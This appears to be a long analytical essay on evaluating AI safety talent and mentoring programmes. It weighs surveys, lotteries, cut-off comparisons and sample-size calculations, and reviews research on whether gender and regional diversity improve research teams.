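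Most of the initiatives covered so far measure only attendance and satisfaction. The women's hackathon published its attendance, Magnify published its average rating, and Athena published what its fellows expected to gain. Condor Camp did better by asking alumni what they were doing six or twelve months later. MATS has mentors rate their fellows' work on four scales, but found that a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in these ratings. Mentors who think well of a fellow seem to rate them higher on every scale, so the ratings are a poor guide to which skills improved.

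### Surveys, head counts and career tracking

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) estimates that at least $70 million has gone into programmes that train people for AI safety. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 of these programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, LASR Labs and Apart Research. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave its full cost per outcome.

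Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the funder Coefficient Giving has made several detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them. Funders may therefore know more than is public, but applicants and other donors can't check their conclusions. The audit also prompted the bootcamp ML4Good to publish an assessment it had used only in a funding application. ML4Good reported its response rate and tried to estimate results for people who had not replied. It plans to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

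Surveys of alumni are the most common source of career figures, and their main weakness is that the people who reply may not be typical. The 2025 MATS survey had 123 respondents. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, puts the number of MATS alumni at about 446 in January 2026, so only about 28% seem to have answered. MATS could match 106 respondents to a cohort, and its table lists about 101 of them (95%) at an AI safety organisation. The table also lists about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so most people must be counted in both groups. The accompanying commentary gives a range of 50% to more than 80% for AI safety organisations. One can safely conclude only that most respondents were still working in or near the field.

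An earlier survey shows how much missing replies can matter. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four rounds, 46% of the total. Of those 72, 78% were doing alignment research. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% also includes people researching "independently" (29% of respondents), which could describe a researcher with a grant or one who can't find a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and had begun to doubt that their work would make a difference.

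MATS also asked what would have happened without the fellowship, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have appeared. Combining those answers counts a person who saw a small chance of missing out the same as one who was nearly sure. In the same survey, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, though willingness to work unpaid also depends on savings, and a motivated person without contacts might still not have found a mentor.

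BlueDot Impact avoided the problem of missing replies by checking people's online profiles. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 people whom BlueDot offered a place, at a cost of about £440 per student. From their application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, using the profiles and a supplementary survey, it counted 123 who were (36%, which BlueDot gives as 37%).

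Much of this rise could have happened without the course, because the whole field was growing quickly and 85 of the 105 newcomers had already said they wanted to join it. BlueDot believes most of the other 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. By its own estimate, then, the course brought at most about 6% of the people it admitted into the field, well below the 31-point rise in the headline figures. At £440 per student, that comes to roughly £7,500 for each person it brought in, which would still be cheap compared with a fellowship. BlueDot says the course also helped the 85 who were already interested find good roles sooner.

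BlueDot could have tested these judgements with information it already had. It received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so it could have searched the profiles of the other 108 applicants in the same way. If 10 of them now worked on AI safety, the course would look very effective, whereas if 35 did, it would seem to have changed little.

The largest tracking exercise covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, whose profiles Chris Clay compiled by hand. It is useful for tracing routes between programmes. Of these alumni, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so separate placement figures could count them twice. The dataset has no control group, and Clay has publicly asked for help in working out how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. According to Thomas-Walters, nobody seems to have worked this out.

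None of these published results is broken down by gender or region. MATS has pass rates for women and men, but outsiders cannot tell whether the women it admits are as likely as the men to be in the field two years later. Breaking down the 2025 survey by gender would allow only a rough comparison. If women replied in proportion to their share of successful applicants, about 35 of the 123 respondents were women, and a gap of less than about 16 percentage points between women and men could easily be due to chance. BlueDot's method would give a larger sample, although online searches could miss people who change their surname or use professional networks in another language.

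### The CeMENT trial

The longest controlled study of mentoring for women researchers comes from economics. In 2004 a committee of the American Economic Association began CeMENT, a series of two-day workshops for women in junior academic posts. The workshops put participants in groups of four or five by research area, each with one or two senior mentors. Each participant circulated a paper, which her group discussed for about an hour. Panels covered publishing, grants, tenure (a permanent academic post) and life outside work.

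The workshops had more suitable applicants than places, so the organisers sorted applicants by research area and chose at random within each group, for example taking five women out of eight. They told everyone that the choice had been random, which was probably less discouraging than an ordinary rejection.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported on the first three workshops, with 126 participants and 91 controls. As they left, participants rated the workshop's helpfulness at an average of 6.63 out of 7. In the 2004 group, participants had about one more publication than controls after one year, a difference that could have been due to chance, but three more after five years. An organiser who stopped measuring after one year might have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

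By chance, every applicant from a top-ten department won a place in the 2006 draw, so participants and controls were unevenly matched. Adjusting for women's earlier jobs and publications reduced the estimated effects, but participants from 2004 were still 20 percentage points more likely than controls to have published in a top journal after five years. A programme with 13 places could easily end up with the same imbalance, so it should record applicants' experience before the draw and draw lots separately among stronger and weaker candidates.

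Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 women from six workshops for 4 to 14 years. They estimate that attending made a woman 11 percentage points more likely to hold a permanent post or one that could lead to tenure. They also estimate that it made her 9.3 points more likely to have tenure in one of the world's top 50 departments, which only 12.6% of the sample had. The margins of error are wide, about 11 points either way on the first estimate and 8 on the second.

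CeMENT had no clear effect on whether women had tenure at all. Participants were 12 percentage points less likely than controls to have tenure in an unranked department, which roughly cancelled the gains at better-known ones. The workshop seems to have kept more women in academic research and moved some of them to stronger departments. Participants also had about 1.6 more publications before tenure, but publications and grants accounted for only about a third of the gain at top-50 departments. Ginther and colleagues suggest that role models, contacts and knowledge of the system may explain some of the rest.

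If AI safety programmes allocated places by lottery, some applicants who lost would reapply and attend later, as happened with CeMENT. Of the 163 women who lost the CeMENT draw, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Dropping them from the control group would have biased the comparison, since women who reapply are likely to be unusually determined, so Ginther and colleagues compared women by the result of their original draw and adjusted for later attendance. If everyone who won the draw attended, and so did 17% of those who lost, a gap of 9 points between the groups would imply that attending had an effect of about 11 points.

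### Trials in engineering and technology

A trial at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether a mentor's gender matters. Dennehy and Dasgupta randomly assigned 150 women who planned to study engineering to a female student mentor, a male one or none. The pairs typically met four times over the first year. The students did not know that the study was about mentoring, so those without a mentor had no reason to feel left out. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse reviewed the trial in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences* (2021) and found that it meets the department's standards without reservations.

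After the first year, all the women with female mentors were still studying engineering, compared with 82% of those with male mentors and 89% of those with no mentor. But Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022), in *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts*, followed the same women until a year after graduation and found no statistically significant difference between the groups in engineering degrees.

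| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Degree in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |
| Engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |

Women with female mentors were more likely to complete a science or technology degree than the other two groups combined. The difference between 92% and 81%, the most useful comparison for an organiser deciding whether to offer mentoring at all, was not statistically significant. The internship result is stronger, though it is based on answers from 125 of the 150 women. Mentoring made no difference to grades. Women with female mentors kept their confidence in their engineering ability while the others lost some, and Wu and colleagues think this explains much of the benefit.

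Most earlier experiments with role models took place in laboratories and measured effects immediately or within two weeks. They therefore provide little evidence that a talk or social evening will change someone's career, even if it makes the audience feel more welcome.

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) reports a study of women in Poland who were trying to move into technology jobs. Athey and Palikot randomly allocated places in two oversubscribed programmes, one that built contacts through mentoring and one that set challenges to produce evidence of skill. After twelve months, mentoring had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points and the challenges had raised it by 11.

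Each programme helped different women, depending on where they lived, their career stage and their qualifications. Athey and Palikot estimate that using an algorithm to match women to programmes would do 86% better than assigning them at random and 11% better than letting experts choose who gets mentoring. A women's mentorship programme in AI safety might likewise do more good by choosing applicants who lack contacts rather than the strongest candidates overall.

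### Which findings carry over to AI safety

The Polish participants most resemble the people AI safety programmes want to reach, since many were adults changing careers who needed contacts or proof of skill. Athena provides contacts, and Apart's hackathons give participants work to show employers. But a woman in Poland could apply to a whole industry, while people entering AI safety compete for posts in a field of about 1,100 people, where one job attracted 670 applications. Even if mentoring improved their skills and contacts just as much, fewer of them would find a job.

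CeMENT's format would be easy to copy. Athena's fellows could exchange drafts in small groups organised by research topic, and two days of discussion cost much less than a ten-week fellowship. But the economists already had doctorates and academic jobs, so CeMENT provides evidence about keeping women in research, not recruiting them. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a workshop for women a year or two into their first research post. Their later papers and jobs would be easy to trace, as the economists' were.

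The engineering trial is relevant to how Athena chooses mentors, since Athena's eligibility rule covers fellows but not mentors. In the Massachusetts trial, students with male mentors did not do statistically significantly better than students with no mentor on any outcome in the table. However, the students were beginners, and their mentors were only a few years ahead of them. A senior man in AI safety can offer a reference and introductions that an undergraduate mentor can't. The trial is a good reason to give newcomers some contact with women slightly ahead of them, but a weak reason to turn away experienced male mentors in a field short of mentors.

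### Lotteries

A lottery provides the clearest evidence because winners and losers should be alike on average. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose participants at random from everyone who meets its minimum standard, or admit its clear favourites and draw lots only among borderline applicants. Neither method changes the number of places.

Commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit have objected to borderline lotteries. Kidd argues that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that time is too short to give the best mentors weaker fellows. This is a strong argument against randomising a whole MATS round, but a weaker one when a mentor has one place left and likes two candidates equally. Another commenter thought it unfair for the top candidate to lose a place by chance, which a borderline lottery also avoids.

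One supporter of lotteries proposed giving the losers a certificate showing that they had met the standard. This would give the control group part of what a fellowship provides, a stronger CV, so the trial would underestimate the fellowship's effect. In the 2025 MATS survey, 30 respondents credited the programme with strengthening their CVs.

A more serious limitation is that a borderline lottery cannot measure what a programme does for its best participants. A commenter who has selected people for ML4Good expects the top three in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has data to settle this. The effect on borderline applicants is the right measure for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, but it is less useful for deciding whether the programme should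 exist.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, which doesn't require admitting people by lottery. In a hypothetical programme that admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who score 71 are much like those who score 69. If 45% of the people just above the cutoff later do research and 30% of those just below it do, the difference of 15 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on people near the cutoff. Because higher scorers tend to do better anyway, analysts usually fit a trend on each side and measure the jump between the trends at the cutoff.

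The method works because scores are a rough guide to ability. In one exercise that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher compared early and later impressions of 60 junior researchers. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A gap of a few marks near a cut-off is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

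The score must also determine who gets in, which it does not do at MATS. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants to the empirical track passed the main cut-off and went on to the mentors, but MATS found that mentors almost never ranked people who had only just passed. Comparing applicants just above and below that cut-off would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship, because hardly anyone in either group attended. It would be better to compare the last people on each mentor's list to receive an offer with the first on the waiting list, which had about 63 names. ML4Good poses a different difficulty because it sometimes sets a fixed standard and adjusts the size of its cohort, though the same commenter acknowledged that this still leaves a line between the last person admitted and the first rejected.

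### Following up rejected applicants

The cheapest design is to compare participants with applicants the programme rejected. Organisers already have the applicants' names and scores, and can often find their jobs and papers online. Using only the strongest rejected applicants limits the selection effect, but the result will still tend to overstate the programme's effect somewhat. If many rejected applicants attend another fellowship, that biases the result in the opposite direction, because the comparison then measures one programme against another.

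Two randomised trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to work for animals, show why public records are better than surveys for measuring career changes. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes the trials, one of a one-hour advice call with 134 applicants and one of a nine-week online course with 321. The charity found encouraging differences after six months, but more people in the control groups had failed to answer the follow-up survey. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, none of the differences was statistically significant. The charity also checked everyone's LinkedIn profiles, a method that did not depend on who replied, and again found promising signs. It checked them 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which was probably too soon for most of them to have changed jobs.

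Organisers who study their own rejected applicants could be tempted to publish only flattering results. Commenters on the audit suggested announcing the method and the outcomes to be measured in advance, and having someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted judge whether each person works in AI safety. Organisers also need permission or another legal basis to use application data for such a study. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a tick-box for this to the application form, which would take almost no effort and make every later study easier.

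Organisers should also record when each person first found work in the field. Kidd says that MATS aims mainly to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and not always to recruit people who would never have entered otherwise. A fellowship could get people into the field sooner and still show no difference in employment between fellows and rejected applicants after five years, because the rejected applicants had caught up.

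### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 30% of suitable applicants would do AI safety research two years later without a programme, and that the programme raises this to 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). The number of people needed in each group is then:

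n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50))² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 93

Here 0.40 is the average of the two rates, 0.20 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. A programme the size of Athena would need about seven cohorts of 13 fellows, and as many controls as fellows. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more people.

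| Rate without the programme | Rate with it | People in each group | Cohorts of 13 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 45% | 163 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 | 27.4 |

Athena would need more than twelve cohorts to detect a 15-point effect, the size of the Polish mentoring programme's. A lottery among borderline applicants would take even longer. If Athena filled seven of its 13 places directly and drew lots among 12 women for the other six, it would need about 16 rounds to detect even a 20-point effect.

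These figures also assume that nobody in the control group joins the programme later. About 26% of applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, and the same share of CeMENT's controls reapplied. If 17% of controls eventually attended, as in CeMENT, the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to under 17, and the number of people needed in each group would rise from 93 to about 138.

A single small cohort can detect only a very large effect. With 13 fellows and 13 controls, a programme that raised the rate from 30% to 50% would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in six. A non-significant result from such a trial would therefore not show that the programme had failed, and organisers could still publish the numbers in a form that others can add to later.

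Several programmes could reach a useful sample size by combining their data. Thomas-Walters favours this, while accepting that a combined study would give less information about any one programme. Combining data would work best for similar programmes, such as the full-time research fellowships. A combined figure for Athena, MATS and a weekend hackathon would be hard to interpret.

Finding out whether fellowships help women in particular takes longer. Only 30 of the applicants who passed in MATS's summer 2026 round, including those on the waiting list, identified themselves as women. Even if half of them had been controls, MATS would have needed about six such rounds to reach 93 in each group. A study of applicants from one region would probably take longer still. Programmes would therefore have to agree on the same questions about gender and region before they start, because they can't easily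 collect the answers years later.

### When someone else would have taken the job

Even a perfect lottery measures only a programme's effect on its participants. It cannot show whether they displaced equally good candidates, as an Athena fellow might by winning a MATS place. The trials in other fields do not show this either, since a woman who gains tenure in a top-50 economics department may take a post that another economist would have had.

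The risk seems high for fellowships that mainly help their participants compete with other applicants for jobs. Respondents to the 2025 MATS survey named greater skill 32 times as a way the fellowship had helped them. They named a stronger CV, contacts or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. Those benefits can still help the field if they lead employers to notice good candidates they would have overlooked, or save employers the work of assessing hundreds of applications.

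Employers could provide the missing evidence. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they appoint someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if that person had not applied. The answers would probably differ by seniority. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS found that the main shortage was of senior researchers able to supervise others. A programme that brings an experienced woman into a senior post is much more likely to add to the field than one that helps a recent graduate win a junior job with hundreds of applicants.

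## Whether wider recruitment improves the research

A programme can change its participants' careers without improving AI safety research. Some critics expect programmes for women or for particular regions to make the research worse by distracting a small field from urgent work.

Their case rests mostly on the shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers. Time spent mentoring one newcomer leaves less for others, so if dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, mentors should prioritize whoever will contribute soonest. A researcher's gender or nationality also seems to make no difference on most technical problems, since a method for working out what goes on inside a model works or fails regardless of who invented it. Someone who accepts this case can still value diversity for its own sake but rank it well below preventing a catastrophe. Lewis, who supports Athena,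 anticipated this reply in the comments on Athena's announcement and offered the talent argument to avoid it.

How much the criticism matters depends on how much time an initiative takes. Sending a notice to a mailing list takes a few minutes. Athena planned an hour of mentoring a week for each of its 13 fellows, or about 110 hours over two months, nearly three weeks of full-time work for one researcher. The Oxford retreat took more time. Critics have little reason to object to the notice, but they can fairly ask what Athena's mentors would otherwise have done with those hours.

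### The dispute over Athena's sources

Athena's announcement cited four sources for the benefits of diversity and of women-only programmes. A commenter called Larks looked up all four:

- A 2014 *National Geographic* article gave examples of male researchers overlooking women's needs, for instance in work on drugs and seat belts. Larks thought this had little bearing on interpretability, because AI systems are neither male nor female.
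- A study of an all-women project group in a software engineering course covered seven people.
- A study of a programme for women in science covered 74 people and mainly reported that they liked it.
- A web page quoted Oxfam on women in politics, with no link to the research behind the quotation.

Neither study had a control group or random assignment, and in both the researcher took part in what was being studied. Larks concluded that the sources had very little scientific merit. The woman with five years in the field, who strongly supports Athena, agreed that they were too weak to support the claims. Better versions of the studies would still not have settled much, because they looked at how women experienced a course or programme, not at whether a research field made more progress.

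Short replied that the case for Athena rested mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, and regretted giving the papers so much prominence. Short also rejected the choice between reducing catastrophic risk and supporting women, since the programme was meant to do both. Interviews are a good way to find out why women leave a field or can't find mentors, but they can't show that the research improves when those women stay. Short offered only an intuition on that point, and added that the results would speak for themselves. Another commenter asked which results would count as success and which as failure, but no one in the thread answered.

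One commenter defended Athena by pointing out that AI safety researchers themselves often build on forum posts and preprints. Critics rarely ask other programmes for as much evidence, and none of the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison of participants with non-participants. But this is a better reason to ask the other programmes for evidence than to excuse Athena.

Commenters in the thread also argued about whether male-dominated fields exclude women, which must be at least partly true for the talent argument to hold. A sceptic quoted an audit of American and Canadian computer science departments by Stankovic and Aspray (2003). Women with new doctorates received 0.55 job offers per application and men 0.19, but the women applied for 6 posts each and the men for 25. That works out to about 3.3 offers for each woman and 4.8 for each man. The audit is more than twenty years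 old, and women may have applied only where they had a good chance, which would have raised their offer rate. Still, it suggests that the main obstacle was the smaller number of applications from women rather than bias among selectors. The data from MATS suggest the same, since women and men pass at about the same rate but far fewer women apply.

### What a larger applicant pool is worth

The talent argument can be put into numbers. Suppose 100 people apply for 8 places, their scores follow a bell curve, and selectors take the top 8. The average score of those admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is:

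average score = height of the bell curve at the cut-off ÷ share admitted

If 8 of 100 applicants are admitted, the cut-off is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve's height there is 0.1487, so those admitted average 0.1487 ÷ 0.08 = 1.86 standard deviations above the mean. If outreach brings in 30 more applicants with the same distribution of ability and the number of places stays at 8, the share admitted falls to 6.15%, the cut-off rises to 1.54, and the average rises to 0.1215 ÷ 0.0615 = 1.97.

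A 30% increase in applicants is realistic. If as many women as men had applied to MATS in summer 2026, it would have had 36% more applicants who gave their gender as male or female.

The gain in scores is 0.11 or 0.12 standard deviations, depending on rounding, but scores are only a rough guide to later work. MATS found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, a correlation of about 0.5. Halving the gain to account for this leaves an improvement in performance of about 0.06 standard deviations. If someone picked one fellow at random from each version of the programme, the fellow from the larger pool would do better about 52% of the time.

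This is a small improvement, about what a fellowship would get by raising the correlation between its scores and later performance from 0.50 to 0.53. It matters more if a few exceptional people produce most of the important research. Under the same assumptions, a fellowship with 120 places would go from about 7.0 to 7.9 fellows whose later performance would put them in the top 1% of the original pool. One more exceptional researcher per round could easily justify sending some emails and spending a few extra days on scoring.

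The result also depends on who responds to the outreach.

| New applicants, compared with existing ones | Average score of those admitted | Gain in later performance | Share of places going to new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 standard deviation weaker | 1.87 | less than 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.5 weaker | 1.90 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Equal | 1.97 | 0.06 | 23% |
| 0.5 stronger | 2.14 | 0.14 | 44% |

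Weaker newcomers don't lower the standard, because selectors turn most of them away. The table is based on the assumption that a given score predicts the same performance whoever earned it. If that is true, a larger pool can do no harm except by taking up time, and critics are wrong to expect outreach to dilute quality. The last row shows that 30 strong applicants would add more than twice as much as 30 average ones, which is a reason to approach promising individuals directly instead of advertising widely.

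Reserving places for newcomers would lower the average score only slightly. If newcomers were half a standard deviation weaker and the programme reserved 23% of its places for them, matching their share of applicants, the average would be 1.86, compared with 1.90 under open competition. That is still no lower than before the outreach. The average would fall below its starting point only if the programme reserved a larger share of places or the gap in ability were wider.

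Scores can also be unfair to newcomers. If newcomers were as able as everyone else but a rubric lowered their scores by half a standard deviation, they would win 9% of the places instead of 23%. The gain in performance would fall only from 0.06 to 0.04. An unfair rubric could therefore do a lot of harm to the people it excludes while barely affecting the research, so organisers who look only at research quality might never notice it.

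Critics have a stronger argument about mentor time. In the fellowship with 120 places, about 28 would go to newcomers of equal ability. If each of them needed a quarter more of a mentor's time, the same mentors could supervise only about 113 fellows, seven fewer than before. Those fellows would be better on average by about 0.07 standard deviations. The smaller group would produce more overall only if one standard deviation of performance is worth at least about 80% of what an average fellow contributes. That could well be true in research, where output varies enormously, but nobody has measured it in AI safety. Some newcomers, such as mid-career engineers and officials, would need less supervision than usual, so recruiting them would let the same mentors supervise more fellows.

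Such gains are hard to see in MATS's own data. Across rounds 6 to 9, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows whom mentors rated highly stayed between about 25% and 35%. Yet the number of applicants who gave their gender as male or female rose by 64% between rounds 7 and 8 alone. In its analysis, MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring rubric does. The flat ratings neither confirm nor refute this, because a gain of 0.06 standard deviations would be too small to see in them, and mentors may judge each fellow against the others they have had recently.

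### The theorem about diverse problem solvers

People who make the ideas argument often appeal to a mathematical result from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their model has a set of possible solutions, exactly one of which is best. A problem solver is a fixed rule for moving from one solution to another until the rule finds no further improvement. When one solver gets stuck, the next carries on from the same place. The theorem assumes that:

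1. a solver never ends up somewhere worse than where it started, and running it twice in a row achieves nothing extra;
2. no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
3. for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it;
4. one solver has a better average result than any other.

Hong and Page prove that, under these conditions, a sufficiently large group of randomly drawn solvers will outperform an equally large group of the top performers from a much bigger draw. A large enough random group includes every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best solution. The top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places.

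They also ran a simulation that placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 around a circle. Each solver searched for higher values using three step lengths of up to 20 places. Ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average of 96.1, compared with 93.5 for the ten best individual solvers. But the solvers differed very little in ability. In one run with steps of up to 12 places, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random barely lowered the group's average ability. A fellowship that admits 8% of its applicants can't assume that those it rejects are nearly as good as those it admits.

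The mathematician Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If no solver always succeeds alone but all of them together always do, the whole set must beat copies of one member. In Thompson's example with six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will be fifty copies of the best solver. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, and people who share a method can still divide up the work. Thompson also found that the proof needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value.

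When Thompson reran the simulation, random groups beat the best individuals. But the groups Thompson built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity were the cause of the random groups' success, the most diverse groups should have done better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyses the models, and likewise concludes that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

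Ten people who all get stuck in the same place still gain more from someone with a different method than from an eleventh person like themselves. A fellowship could act on this by asking what each applicant would add to those it has already chosen. But Hong and Page limit their claims to differences in method, which they call "functional diversity", and they warn that groups with members of different identities often have more conflict and less trust. Gender and nationality matter in their model only to the extent that they go along with different ways of approaching a problem.

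In an interview with Farrell in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page accepts that choosing for diversity can sometimes lower quality, but objects to treating ability as a single scale and a group's ability as the sum of its members' abilities. Treating a group's ability as a sum is reasonable for a fellowship in which each person works alone with a mentor, but less so for LASR Labs, where people work in teams.

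### Experiments with small groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so the researchers could give each group a single score for collective intelligence. The score had a correlation of 0.23 with the share of women in the group and 0.15 with members' average intelligence.

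A correlation of 0.23 means that the share of women accounts for about 5% of the variation in group scores. It is also not evidence for mixing men and women, because if scores rise steadily with the share of women, all-female groups would score highest. Woolley and colleagues attribute most of the link to social sensitivity, which they measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on this test. Groups also did worse when a few people dominated the conversation. A fellowship could act on both findings without considering anyone's gender, for example by teaching mentors to run meetings in which everybody speaks.

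Other researchers dispute that individual intelligence matters as little as it seemed to. *Smart groups of smart people* reports three new studies with 312 people, in which members' IQs explained around 80% of the differences between groups. But *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found that the share of women predicted performance through social perceptiveness. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in these data, how members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. The tasks, which take minutes or hours, also do not much resemble months of research.

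Work on creativity is no clearer. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reviews earlier studies, some of which found positive effects, some negative effects and some no effect. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* calls the evidence on gender and team performance inconclusive, and cites one study in which the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for members' individual abilities.

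### Teams at work

In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, the broadest evidence on real teams. They searched in 13 languages and registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results.

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Average correlation with performance | Share of differences it accounts for |
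|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, nationality | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 | 0.18% |

All three averages are positive but tiny, and individual results vary widely. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues expect most individual correlations to lie between about −0.18 and 0.21, so some teams gain noticeably and others lose. On complex tasks, the link was somewhat more positive for cognitive and job-related diversity, but not for demographic diversity. Since AI safety research is complex work, this mildly supports mixing people with different training.

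The studies don't closely match AI safety research. About 43% of the samples were top management teams, and few of the results on demographic diversity concerned race or ethnicity. Even so, a large general benefit from demographic diversity would have shown up somewhere in the 615 reports. Wallrich and colleagues conclude that promises of better performance may not be the best argument for diversity initiatives, but that this doesn't affect the moral and legal case for equal opportunities. *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration*, a guide to research teams, likewise states that teams benefit from differences in expertise and education but not from differences in race and gender by themselves.

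*Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) reports that, among 22 scientific working groups, more diverse teams produced more papers and citations, apparently because they drew on a wider range of disciplines. Members of these teams were less satisfied and thought their groups less effective, although gender balance seemed to offset this. An organiser who relied on exit surveys could therefore underrate a productive team.

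### Evidence from millions of papers

The most favourable findings for gender diversity come from research on scientific papers. In *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) studied 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000 and estimated authors' gender from their names. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that researchers rarely cite together. Among teams of more than six, 48% of papers by mixed-gender teams were novel, compared with 44% of papers by single-gender teams. Mixed teams were also more likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations (10.2% against 8.9%).

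These gaps of 4 and 1.3 percentage points are worth having if gender mixing causes them, but Yang and colleagues state that their study is not causal. Mixed teams also had wider expertise, larger networks and members from more countries. Controlling for these differences shrank the advantage but did not remove it, as did comparing papers by the same researchers. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the choice of comparison group. Women were 42% of the authors, so if teams of seven formed at random, only about 2% would be all men or all women. Such unusual teams may differ from the rest in ways that no control captures. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* also finds a link between gender diversity and impact, and warns that leaving out relevant controls can inflate it.

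Even if the effect is entirely real, it would be an effect of mixing teams, which a field can do without recruiting anyone. Yang and colleagues found up to 17% less mixing than expected by chance. LASR Labs, for example, could put the women and men it already has on the same teams.

*Disentangling the collaboration premium* finds that teams spread across countries get more citations. It also cites earlier work in which international teams produced less novel research, perhaps because risky ideas are harder to agree on at a distance. Citations alone may therefore be a misleading measure of how original a regional fellowship's research is.

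Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied individuals, which is closer to what recruitment changes. They analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015 and counted how often each was the first to link two concepts, such as HIV and monkeys. Among students in the same discipline, university and year, women made more new links than men, and non-white students made more than white students. But later researchers took up the links made by women and non-white students less often.

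The lower uptake may mean that other scientists overlooked good ideas or that the ideas were less useful. A new link isn't necessarily a good one, and nobody ever took up about half of all new links. Women's links also joined more distant concepts, which explains part of the difference. The career results give some support to the first explanation. At a typical level of uptake, students whose gender was in the minority in their discipline were about 4% less likely than other students to become research faculty. When uptake was much higher, the gap was 15%. So even ideas that others had adopted seemed to help these students' careers less, though people also leave universities for reasons unrelated to how others treat their ideas.

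If neglect is the explanation, recruiting people with unusual ideas will not be enough, because a mentor who ranks applicants by how closely they fit an existing project may still reject those ideas.

### Training and demographic difference

A commenter on Athena's announcement suggested that gender diversity might help indirectly, because women more often train in fields such as biology and psychology. Another commenter agreed and replied that Athena should in that case favour applicants with those backgrounds. This seems right, because if new ideas come from training, a fellowship can select for that training directly, as PIBBSS does, regardless of the applicant's gender.

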